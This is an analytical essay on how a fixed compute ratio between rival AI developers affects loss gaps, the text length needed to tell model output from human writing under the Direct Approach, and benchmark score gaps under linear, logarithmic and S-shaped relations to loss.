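Loss is an average per token, but people use models to write whole emails, programs and papers. On Epoch's fit, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has a loss 0.048 nats per token lower than one trained with a tenth as much compute. The significance of that gap depends on the length of the text.

### How evidence accumulates

Suppose both models score the same passage of real text. Each token contributes ln(q_strong/q_weak) to the comparison, where q_strong and q_weak are the probabilities the two models gave it. Some contributions are negative because the weaker model gave those tokens a higher probability, but the average is L_weak − L_strong. The absolute loss gap is therefore the average evidence per token in favour of the stronger model.

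Over 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.048 nats per token adds up to 48 nats, so the stronger model typically gives the passage e⁴⁸, or about 7×10²⁰, times the probability that the weaker model does. If both developers have a thousand times more compute, the gap falls to 0.014 nats per token and the factor falls to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turned this around and asked how much text it takes to show which of two models predicts better. Their answer is inversely proportional to the absolute gap. At 95 per cent confidence it is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which is 55 tokens for a gap of 0.048 nats and 189 for 0.014. They take the growing length as a sign that the two models are becoming interchangeable. (They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, so their compute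 ratio grows without limit, and the gap in loss still closes in the end.)

The formula behind the 95 per cent figure gives the right error rate only when one of the two models is the true source of the text, and here neither is. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the running total fluctuates much more than the formula predicts, and the test picks the wrong model roughly a third of the time at 55 tokens. If the weaker model makes the same errors as the stronger one, only larger, the test is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

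### The sequential test

A similar calculation uses the reducible loss R and replaces the stronger model with the true source of the text. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses this calculation to estimate how much training compute would be enough for AI that could transform the economy. Epoch AI calls this method the Direct Approach.

A loss gap can be interpreted by imagining an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether people or the model wrote it. The judge knows both the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q, and starts with even odds. Each token then adds ln(p/q) to the log odds that people wrote the text. If they did, the average addition per token is the KL divergence, which equals the loss gap R if the irreducible loss E is the entropy of the text.

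The judge stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 either way, so when their logarithm reaches plus or minus ln 99, about 4.6. On real text that total is +4.6 in 99 cases out of 100 and −4.6 in the other, which averages 4.5. By a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, this average equals the expected number of tokens times the average evidence per token. The expected number is therefore 4.5/R. Ignoring the rare wrong verdicts gives the slightly simpler

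N ≈ ln 99 / R ≈ 4.6 / R

For the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the judge needs about 210 tosses to tell it from the weaker model and about 820 to tell it from the stronger one.

The formula treats the evidence as arriving in small, steady amounts. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that a model might be nearly perfect most of the time and occasionally make an error that identifies it at once, as when an image generator draws a hand badly. Suppose evidence worth 20 nats appears once in every 1,000 tokens and the rest of the text is uninformative. The KL divergence is then about 0.019 nats per token, and the formula gives 240 tokens, but the judge has to read about 1,000 to reach the clue. Sempere didn't expect this to cause much error overall, though two models with the same loss can take very different lengths of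 text to detect.

To apply the formula, Barnett and Besiroglu also model language as a stationary and ergodic process, meaning that its statistics don't change along the text and that one long enough sample reveals all of them. They say that real language is neither, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back, but defend the assumption as a useful approximation. Sempere accepted the assumption as reasonable but was wary of it, and wondered whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries could fit it.

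The result for average evidence holds without either property, because the KL divergence of a whole text is always the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. But without them, the evidence in a single text may be far from the average. If half of all texts had a reducible loss of 0.02 nats per token and half had 0.17, the average would be 0.095, and the formula would give 48 tokens. The judge would need about 230 tokens for the first kind of text and 27 for the second.

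*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tested a detector with access to the probabilities of the model suspected of writing the text. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, its success rate levelled off after 20 to 30 tokens on news and stories, but only after 50 to 100 on factual passages, where people and models write more alike. These lengths are of the same order as the formula's, although the detector does not know the true probabilities and so is not an ideal judge.

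### Human judges

A human judge notices far less than an ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by dividing each update by a constant, the slowdown factor, which multiplies the number of tokens needed by the same constant. Nobody had measured this factor, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* took its default values from an internal poll, which gave a median of 53.1, with 9.84 at the 15th percentile and 290 at the 85th. At 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch's fit, an ideal judge needs 49 tokens, so a human judge would need about 2,600 at the median, 480 at the 15th percentile and 14,000 at the 85th.

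Sempere found the slowdown factor irritating because judges who knew that they updated too slowly could simply update faster. He thought it more likely that people sometimes read evidence as pointing the wrong way. Barnett and Besiroglu's paper contains a partial answer to his objection, a second version of the factor in which people notice only a fraction of the evidence. This version gives the same expected result, and judges cannot correct for evidence they did not notice. Misread evidence would also act like a slowdown. If judges misread 40 per cent of the evidence, it would cancel out another 40 per cent, leaving a fifth, so they would need five times as much text.

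When comparing two developers, it matters more whether the factor is the same for both of their models. If a better model makes subtler mistakes, people may miss a larger share of them, which would make its advantage look larger to human judges than to an ideal judge.

### A constant ratio of lengths

With a constant slowdown factor s, the number of tokens is 4.6·s/R. Dividing the stronger model's number by the weaker model's gives

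N_strong / N_weak = R_weak / R_strong = r^γ

The confidence level and the slowdown factor both cancel in the ratio of lengths, so that ratio is fixed whenever the compute ratio is. This is the multiplicative gap from before. The table uses Epoch's fit, a compute ratio of 10 to 1, and the median slowdown of 53.1.

| Stronger developer's compute (FLOP) | Ideal judge, stronger model | Ideal judge, weaker model | Human judge, stronger model | Human judge, weaker model |
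|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 49 tokens | 32 | 2,600 | 1,700 |
| 10²⁶ | 73 | 49 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ | 110 | 73 | 5,900 | 3,900 |
| 10²⁸ | 167 | 110 | 8,800 | 5,900 |

The stronger model's length is 1.51 times the weaker one's in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the difference in tokens more than triples, while the absolute gap in loss falls by 70 per cent. On the original Chinchilla fit, the ratio is 1.43 and the lengths are shorter, with 32 tokens for the stronger model and 22 for the weaker in the top row, and 93 and 65 in the bottom row.

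These lengths grow slowly with compute. The relationship is a straight line only on log-log axes, although Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explainer on the Direct Approach, describes it as linear. A text ten times as long requires about 400,000 times the compute on Epoch's fit and 2.9 million times on the original fit. This makes any forecast sensitive to the required length. When Convergence Analysis raised that length tenfold, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2033 to 2057. When they narrowed the slowdown factor to between 2 and 5, the median moved to 2076.

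The irreducible loss E doesn't cancel, and Sempere called it a "dangling parameter" because it comes only from the fit. Suppose two models have exactly the losses that Epoch's fit predicts for 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The two lengths are then 110 and 73 tokens. Raising E by its standard error of 0.03 changes them to about 400 and 140, a ratio of 2.8. Lowering E by the same amount gives 64 and 50, a ratio of 1.3.

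The problem is worse if E includes loss caused by a limit of the models, such as a short context window, as well as the entropy of the text. If the true entropy were 0.05 nats below the fitted E, the KL divergence could never fall below 0.05, and an ideal judge would identify any model's text after about 92 tokens on average. Both developers' lengths would approach that figure as they scaled up, and the ratio between them would approach 1. With a large enough model and a long enough context, the gap between E and the entropy should become small, but the training runs behind the Chinchilla formula can't show how small.

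### Text the model writes itself

The formula uses the average evidence per token when the text is real. When the model is writing, the relevant quantity is the KL divergence in the other direction,

Σ q ln (q/p)

and the loss does not determine it. For the coin, the two directions hardly differ. They can differ enormously for text. Imagine a model that is perfect except that it puts 1 per cent of its probability, at every token, on words that no person would write there. On real text this costs it only 0.01 nats per token, for which the formula gives 460 tokens. But a judge who reads the model's own text will see an impossible word after 100 tokens on average.

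The loss still limits how badly this can go. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers a judge who reads k tokens that follow a real beginning and were written either by the source or by the model. The judge's advantage is the difference between how often they raise the alarm on the model's text and on real text. For a document of n tokens, the paper proves that no judge can have an advantage larger than

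√( (k/2n) · D )

where D is the KL divergence of the whole document, in the direction that the loss measures. Since D is n times the average per token, the limit is √(k·R/2). In the example with impossible words, R is 0.01, so at 100 tokens the limit is 0.71. The best judge's actual advantage is 0.63.

The limit is uninformative once it reaches 1, at k = 2/R. On Epoch's fit, this happens at 21 tokens for a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP and 14 for its rival, or 48 and 32 when both have a hundred times more compute. The ratio between the two developers' token counts is again 1.51, but the guarantee covers only a sentence or two. Over longer stretches, a model that continues its own text can drift into situations that never come up in real text, where its loss has not been measured.

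Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show this kind of drift in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

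Sinha and colleagues then put a chosen share of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors, and increasing model size did not reduce this effect. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. They found that recent models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, which suggests that the problem comes from how models are trained and used, not from next-token prediction itself. Average loss on real text does not measure how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers.

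### Tasks of fixed and growing length

Barnett and Besiroglu connect these lengths to capability by assuming that a model indistinguishable from an expert is at least about as competent. For example, if no expert can tell a model's chess moves from a grandmaster's in 250 moves, which is longer than almost any game, then the model plays at least about as well as a grandmaster. They note that the reverse does not hold, since a program can be very strong at Go and play nothing like a person. So a model may already be better than people at a task even if they can easily detect it. Epoch AI therefore calls the resulting compute estimate a soft upper bound, and shrinks its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP to 5/7 on a log scale, so that 10³² becomes 10³⁰.

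The assumption has limits in the other direction too. A judge who sees only the text of a scientific paper can't tell whether the experiments took place. Writing papers indistinguishable from real ones would show that a model can reason coherently over thousands of tokens, but not that it can do everything a scientist does.

Suppose, though, that these lengths do track the length of work a model can handle. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP has a length of 110 tokens and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a length of 73, so only the first can handle a 100-token task. If each had a tenth of the compute, neither could handle it, and if each had ten times as much, both could. As both developers scale up, the one with more compute has only a temporary advantage on any fixed task, but the range of task lengths where it has an advantage moves upwards.

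This becomes smoother if we treat the reducible loss R as a rate of serious mistakes. Suppose each token has a chance of a fatal error proportional to R, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover. The probability of completing a task of T tokens is then e^(−c·R·T), where c is a constant. The table uses the value of c·T at which the stronger model succeeds half the time with 10²⁵ FLOP. It compares a task that stays the same length with one that becomes 1.51 times longer for every tenfold increase in compute.

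| Stronger developer's compute (FLOP) | Fixed task, stronger model | Fixed task, weaker model | Growing task, relative length | Growing task, stronger model | Growing task, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 35% | 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 10²⁶ | 63% | 50% | 1.5 | 50% | 35% |
| 10²⁷ | 74% | 63% | 2.3 | 50% | 35% |
| 10²⁸ | 82% | 74% | 3.4 | 50% | 35% |
| 10³⁰ | 91% | 87% | 7.8 | 50% | 35% |

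The stronger model's lead shrinks from 15 percentage points to 4 on the fixed task but stays at 15 on the growing task. If tasks lengthened faster than 1/R, the lead would also disappear, because both models would fail.

This contrast is a heuristic argument and not a published result. The studies here that come closest deal with steps of a task and not with tokens of text. Sinha and colleagues show that if a model gets each step right with probability p, independently and without correcting its mistakes, then the length of task it completes with probability s is

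H = ln s / ln p

At p = 99 per cent, a model has even odds of finishing a task of 69 steps, and at 99.5 per cent, a task of 138 steps. Its score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by only half a percentage point, although it can now do tasks twice as long. Gundlach and colleagues, who argue that models converge, found a related effect. When they counted a task as done only if the model got two or five benchmark questions in a row right, the developer with the growing budget kept its lead for longer.

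The link between R and the error rate is the weakest part of the heuristic. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time had been doubling every seven months. On Epoch's fit, with compute growing fivefold each year, 1/R doubles every 2.4 years, or about every year and a half if algorithms also become 2.5 times more efficient each year. Task lengths have therefore grown much faster than the pre-training loss alone would predict. Either serious mistakes become rarer faster than R falls, or most of the growth comes from something else, such as training done after pre-training. In both cases, 1.51 would be a poor estimate of how many times longer the stronger developer's tasks can be.

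### Tests and revisions

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in 2023 that nobody had tested their method empirically, and proposed some tests. In one, volunteers would reveal a text word by word, stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model had written it, and earn rewards for speed and good calibration. Comparing how much text they needed with how much an ideal judge would need would give the slowdown factor, and repeating this with several models would test whether the factor is constant. They also suggested predicting the compute needed to master noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and checking the predictions against history.

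Epoch AI revised the forecast several times in 2023, mostly by changing its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress. The changelog ends in March 2024, when Epoch AI switched off the interactive controls, and includes no measurement of the slowdown factor. The page still uses the original Chinchilla fit. When Convergence Analysis reran Epoch's code with the refitted parameters, the median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, which moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

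According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Epoch AI's later economic model, GATE, instead sets its compute requirement using the method of an earlier forecast that estimated how much compute it would take to train a human brain.

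## How benchmark scores change as loss falls

The gaps worked out so far are in nats and tokens, but people mostly compare AI developers by their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Under a constant compute ratio, the absolute gap in loss shrinks. Whether the gap in scores also shrinks depends on how scores respond to loss, and researchers who have measured this response disagree about its shape.

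### Whether equal loss means equal scores

If a model's score S depends only on its loss, S = f(L), with the same f for both developers, then the weaker developer trails by the same delay in scores as in loss. That delay is 1.4 years when the compute ratio is 10 to 1 and compute grows fivefold a year. The shape of f determines how many points behind the weaker developer is at any given time.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found good evidence that benchmark scores are a function of loss when the training text stays the same. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text. When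 they plotted scores against training loss, models of all sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly to the same loss. Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly followed a single curve too, although the largest scored below the others early in its training.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the "perplexity–capability correspondence". They rely on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the pattern holds across model sizes, architectures, training settings and even tokenizers, as long as the pre-training text is the same. They also ran their own check on models with 4 to 134 million parameters, using two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the model's internal values. Scores on a few easy tasks,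 such as the simpler ARC science questions, followed one trend for both designs. This is a weak test, because models that small fail at anything difficult. The researchers also warn that changing the training data breaks the correspondence, and rival developers never train on exactly the same text.

### A straight line

Many studies of f use models from a single developer. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models, which have had no training after pre-training. The models came from different developers and had different training text and tokenizers. They measured each model's loss in bits per character on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have seen. For English text, bits per character is almost the same as bits per byte. Every model used a 1,900-token context.

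The average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics fell linearly as the average of these losses rose, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 points. The relationship is also linear within each subject, with correlations of −0.935 for knowledge and common sense, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics.

For knowledge, nineteen models had losses between 0.527 and 0.649 bits per character and average scores between 48 and 63 per cent. A straight line fitted to these results rises 1.4 points for every 0.01 bits per character that loss falls. On Epoch's fit, the loss gap between developers with 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP is 0.048 nats per token. At four characters per token, that is 0.017 bits per character, or 2.4 points. The gap is 1.6 points between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and it falls to 1.1 and then 0.7 points with the next two tenfold increases. The line's typical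 error is 1.9 points, so from 10²⁶ FLOP onwards the effect of a tenfold compute advantage would be smaller than the ordinary scatter between models.

If scores keep rising in a straight line as loss falls, there is also a limit to how much further pre-training can raise them. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the remaining reducible loss is 0.095 nats per token, and eliminating all of it would add 4.8 points at this slope. That is a reason to doubt that the line continues unchanged, and the 19 models provide no evidence about losses below 0.527.

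How strongly benchmark scores correlate with loss depends on the text used to measure loss. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with loss on ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the correlation was −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to models too weak to have the tested abilities.

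### A curve for code

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later found a differently shaped relationship between loss and scores for code models. The study repeated the comparison with newer models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and at first found no clear relationship. The researchers suspected that the tests were the problem, because base models often give answers in the wrong format and some developers include exercises that resemble the tests in their pre-training text.

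To correct for this, they trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers, and stopped when almost none of the model's answers were empty. On one benchmark, this cut the empty answers of a small model, StarCoder2-3B, from 136 to 1. They then tested the models on writing, repairing and explaining code, predicting what code does, and database queries. They measured loss on code that appeared on GitHub between May and November 2024.

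The logarithm of the combined score had a correlation of −0.956 with loss in bits per character. A straight line fitted to the logarithm had a typical error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for one fitted to the scores themselves. These errors are in different units, but the scores never exceed 1, so a small error in the logarithm is also a small error in the score. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing both fits. Their results for single tasks were noisier, especially for repairing code.

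They call the relationship logarithmic, which is easy to misread. The logarithm applies to the score, and the loss enters unchanged, so

S = S₀·e^(−b·R)

where S₀ is the score at the irreducible loss and b is a constant. The ratio of two developers' scores is e raised to b times their absolute loss gap, so it approaches 1 as that gap shrinks. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that a constant compute ratio keeps a constant lead. That would require the score to be linear in the logarithm of the reducible loss,

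S = a − k·ln R

In this case the gain per unit of loss, k/R, keeps rising as R falls. We can check this roughly on the models that Huang and colleagues tested, without knowing the irreducible loss. From the smallest to the largest Llama 2 model, the average knowledge score rises by 1.5 points per 0.01-bit drop in loss at the first step and 1.4 at the second. Across the four Llama 1 models, it rises by 2.4, then 1.5, then just under 1. The gain doesn't rise in either series, though both are short and the scores are noisy. The gain does rise for code, since e^(−b·R) steepens as R falls, but Xuyang and colleagues did not test a formula with ln R, which would have required an irreducible loss for code.

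### Abilities that appear below a threshold

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Emergence fits the argument that chip controls matter more over time, because a developer whose models are below the required size would gain none of the ability from its compute.

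Du and colleagues restated the idea in terms of loss. On eight of their 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of examination questions (MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval) and a set of mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, every model performed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Guessing on MMLU gives 25 per cent because each question has four options. Their formula for the score above chance is

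f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold loss. The value 2.2 applies to their mixture of English and Chinese text and their tokenizer, so it can't be placed on Epoch's curve.

Earlier research had objected to emergence on the grounds that the scoring method can create a threshold even when the model improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model's accuracy per token rises from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, its score rises from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent. Du and colleagues therefore scored the two examinations with measures that change smoothly, such as the probability that a model gives to the right option, and the threshold remained. One of these measures, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. It did improve while loss was still above the threshold, but only to 0.75, the value for a model that gives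 each of the four options a probability of 25 per cent.

If an ability appears at a threshold loss, only the stronger developer has it for as long as the weaker one takes to catch up to the same compute, whether the threshold comes early or late. For example, an ability that starts at R = 0.06 nats requires 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP on Epoch's fit, and the weaker developer reaches that compute when the stronger one has ten times as much.

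The long-run effect depends on how many thresholds there are and at what loss values they occur, which nobody knows. Du and colleagues caution that new tipping points might not appear at larger scales.

### An S-curve for each task

Du and colleagues explain why a model's average loss can't fully determine its benchmark score. The model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its loss on the right answer, which can differ greatly from its average loss over all text. On a multiple-choice question, the model is right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. As the loss on the answers falls, few questions change from wrong to right at first, then many do, and finally only the hardest are left. The percentage of correct answers therefore follows an S-curve between the level of guessing and 100 per cent.

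Meta used this idea in developing its Llama 3 models. It first fitted a scaling law that predicts a model's loss on the text of one benchmark from the number of parameters and training tokens, then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into an accuracy. Researchers at Apple used the same method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) to compare ways of selecting training text. They trained over 500 models, 53 on each dataset, with 6×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP. They did not compare the datasets by training loss because easy text gives a low loss whether or not it is useful.

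If each task has its own scaling law, the compute exponent and the irreducible loss can also differ between tasks. The multiple of 1.51 for a tenfold compute advantage is an average over general text. For the same advantage, a task with a compute exponent of 0.3 would have a multiple of 2.0, and one with an exponent of 0.1 would have 1.26.

### Tasks without a regular pattern

Averages over many benchmarks can hide how irregular individual ones are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed with loss. In 18 tasks (39 per cent), scores followed a smooth, predictable trend that was linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. The other 28 showed sudden jumps, no trend, a lot of noise, scores that rose and then fell, or scores that got worse as loss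 fell.

On a task where scores get worse as loss falls, the developer with more compute scores lower. On a task where scores both rise and fall, the lead can switch from one developer to the other as both scale up.

The same task can also show different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found different trends in three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and then fell in one study but improved consistently in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range. Similarly, as the loss gap between two developers shrinks, it may become too narrow to reveal a trend that exists.

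The finding of 39 per cent is consistent with the correspondence between loss and capability that Lourie and colleagues adopted in 2026, because models with equal losses can have equal scores even if the curve connecting loss to score jumps or reverses direction. It is also consistent with the high correlations reported by Huang and colleagues, who averaged over benchmarks and left out poorly trained models.

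### Score gaps at a ratio of 10 to 1

The table shows how a constant compute ratio of 10 to 1 translates into score points under each shape. The reducible losses come from Epoch's fit and are 0.143, 0.095, 0.063, 0.042 and 0.028 nats for developers with 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP. In the first four rows, the stronger developer starts at a score of 50 and the weaker one at 40. The last two rows use invented S-curves.

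| Assumed link between score and loss | 10²⁵ against 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ against 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ against 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ against 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score linear in loss | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Logarithm of score linear in loss | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Score linear in the logarithm of total loss | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Score linear in the logarithm of reducible loss | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Illustrative S-curve in reducible loss | 3 | 40 | 43 | 10 |
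| Illustrative S-curve in the logarithm of reducible loss | 5 | 37 | 47 | 10 |

If the score is linear in loss, the score gap shrinks in proportion to the absolute loss gap. With the curve that Xuyang and colleagues fitted to code models, the score gap shrinks more slowly in this example. With a much larger b, the gap in points would widen at first but eventually close.

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the logarithm applies to total or reducible loss. The ratio of the reducible losses is constant, and so is the difference between their logarithms, while the logarithms of the total losses become nearly equal. (In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no irreducible loss, the two rows would be the same and the gap would be constant.)

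Since ln R = ln K − γ·ln C, a score that is linear in ln R is also linear in ln C, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Anyone can test this by plotting scores against ln C, without estimating the irreducible loss.

Forecasts that skip the loss also have problems. Lourie and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that early attempts to predict scores directly from parameters, data or compute found a noisy relationship, and that later researchers got more stable trends by using the loss. A constant gain per tenfold increase in compute also can't continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum score. In the table's example, the stronger developer would reach 100 per cent at 10³⁰ FLOP, and the gap would then shrink.

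### Why the gap opens and then closes

The S-curve in the fifth row is

S = 100 / (1 + e^((R − 0.06)/0.01))

with its midpoint at a reducible loss of 0.06 nats and a width of 0.01. It is not a fit to any benchmark. At the five levels of compute it gives scores of 0.02, 2.9, 42.6, 85.8 and 96.1 per cent. The gap between neighbouring developers is small while the task is too hard for both, reaches 43 points when only the stronger one can do most of it, and narrows once both are near the top. At 10²⁹ FLOP against 10²⁸ it would be about 2 points.

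A wider S-curve spreads the effect out. With a width of 0.03, the four gaps are 18, 24, 17 and 10 points.

The stronger developer's lead on such a benchmark appears to grow across the first three columns and to be disappearing in the last two, even though the compute ratio is the same throughout. The lead changes because the two developers' positions on the curve change. A harder benchmark would show the same rise and fall later.

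The S-curve in the sixth row has the same midpoint but depends on the logarithm of R:

S = 100 / (1 + (R/0.06)⁶)

The second curve's scores at the five levels of compute are 0.5, 6.0, 42.7, 89.5 and 99.0 per cent, always within 4 points of the first curve's. But the stronger developer's lead changes differently on the two curves when measured in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. On the first curve, the stronger developer's odds are about 120 times the weaker one's in the first column, then 25, 8 and 4 times. This lead shrinks at every step, even where the gap in points grows. On the second curve, the stronger developer's odds are about 12 times the weaker one's in every column. A single benchmark with a few points of noise could hardly distinguish the two curves.

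Many benchmarks together are more informative than one. Suppose each task in a large set has a sharp threshold, and a developer can do the task exactly when the developer's reducible loss is below it. The difference between the two developers' average scores is then the share of tasks whose thresholds lie between their reducible losses. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 nats, that share is 24 per cent in the first column and falls to 16, 11 and 7 per cent in the columns after it. If they are spread evenly in the logarithm of R, between 0.2 and 0.002 nats, the share is 9 per cent in every column.

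A straight line through average scores can come from many sudden jumps. Whether the average lead shrinks or stays constant depends on how many abilities remain to be gained at very low losses. The next section discusses which tokens still contribute to the loss at that stage, which is a question about rare skills.

### Differences that a bounded score hides

Some of the models Huang and colleagues tested had already saturated a benchmark. Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 had a loss of 0.557 bits per character on web text, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a loss of 0.527. At four characters per token, the difference is 0.083 nats, well above the 0.048 nats by which a tenfold increase in compute reduces loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the likeliest continuation of a scene, Llama 1 scored 84.2 per cent and Llama 2 scored slightly lower, at 83.8. On ARC-Challenge,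 a set of harder science questions, they scored 63.2 and 67.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results on HellaSwag to saturation, as the average model they tested scored above 80 per cent.

Some of the difference between the two models reappears if we count mistakes instead of correct answers. In the last column of the illustrative S-curve, the scores are 96.1 and 85.8 per cent, a gap of only about 10 points, but the weaker developer's model makes 3.6 times as many mistakes. This matters for work in which each mistake has serious consequences. The measure fails when the remaining mistakes come from faulty questions or wrong answer keys, which affect both models equally.

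Benchmark scores also hide differences at the low end of the scale. In the first column of the same curve, the stronger developer's reducible loss is a third lower than the weaker one's, but both score so close to zero that the gap is only 3 points. On a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25 per cent, both models could appear to do no better than chance.

Small gaps are also hard to detect because a test has a limited number of questions. If two models score around 60 per cent and their mistakes are unrelated, a test needs about 3,200 questions to establish a gap of 2.4 points with 95 per cent confidence. It needs about 38,000 to establish a gap of 0.7 points, which is the gap between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP implied by the slope from Huang and colleagues. Models usually fail on many of the same questions, which reduces both numbers. Two developers' models may therefore be reported as equal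 on a benchmark only because it has too few questions to show a difference.

### When the developers' training text differs

Du and colleagues warn that losses measured on different text are not directly comparable. The usual remedy is to test both models on the same held-out text, but Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that the choice of this text can reverse the comparison. They took existing models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two large text collections, and measured their loss on C4 or on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. When the held-out text was C4, the RedPajama models reached a given score on CoQA, a question-answering task, at a higher loss than the C4 models. When it was code, they reached that score at a lower loss than the C4 models.

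On HellaSwag, the two groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on held-out C4 text. When it was measured on held-out code, the C4 models seemed to score much higher than the other group at the same loss. The HellaSwag scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the losses differed. A claim that one developer gets more capability from each nat than another may therefore depend on the text used to measure loss.

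Two models with nearly the same loss can have very different benchmark scores, even when the loss is measured on well-chosen text. In Huang and colleagues' tables, the coding model DeepSeek-Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, has a loss of 0.262 bits per character and an average score of 46.6 per cent. CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, has a loss of 0.268 and an average score of 32.7 per cent. The 14-point difference is far larger than the loss gap would predict. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-Coder's training data included material similar to the tests, but could not verify this.

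Huang and colleagues had more evidence in mathematics. They checked whether models predicted the benchmark questions suspiciously well, and concluded that Alibaba's Qwen models had probably seen some of them in training. The largest Qwen model scored 58.1 per cent on average, while Llemma, a mathematics model with almost the same loss, scored 42.3 per cent. They left the Qwen models out of their fit. They also cite a DeepSeek experiment in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points but did not improve general question answering. That increase is more than four times what the straight line for knowledge scores predicts from a tenfold compute advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP.

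A developer doesn't need to include test questions in its training data to get such an effect. The Apple researchers selected web pages by their similarity to the practice questions of ten benchmarks. Their selection reached the same average score with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than strong existing ways of selecting text, and 4.7 times less than unfiltered text. If the weaker developer had such a method and its rival used one of the existing ones, an actual compute ratio of 10 to 1 would look like a ratio between 3.6 to 1 and 5.6 to 1 on these benchmarks.

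The size of the effect varies with the task. Training on the selected text instead of unfiltered text improved scores as much as using 10.4 times the compute on the easy ARC questions, but only 1.8 times on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The same improvement in data could therefore offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute on the easy ARC questions but leave most of it in place on WinoGrande.

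Selecting text this way can also lower scores on other benchmarks. The Apple researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the ten benchmarks that the selection targeted, their model averaged 66.5 per cent, against 64.8 for a model trained on text from a standard filter. On benchmarks it had not targeted, their model averaged 44.2 against 46.3. A weaker developer that selects its text to suit popular benchmarks can therefore appear to have caught up on those tests while falling further behind on other tasks.

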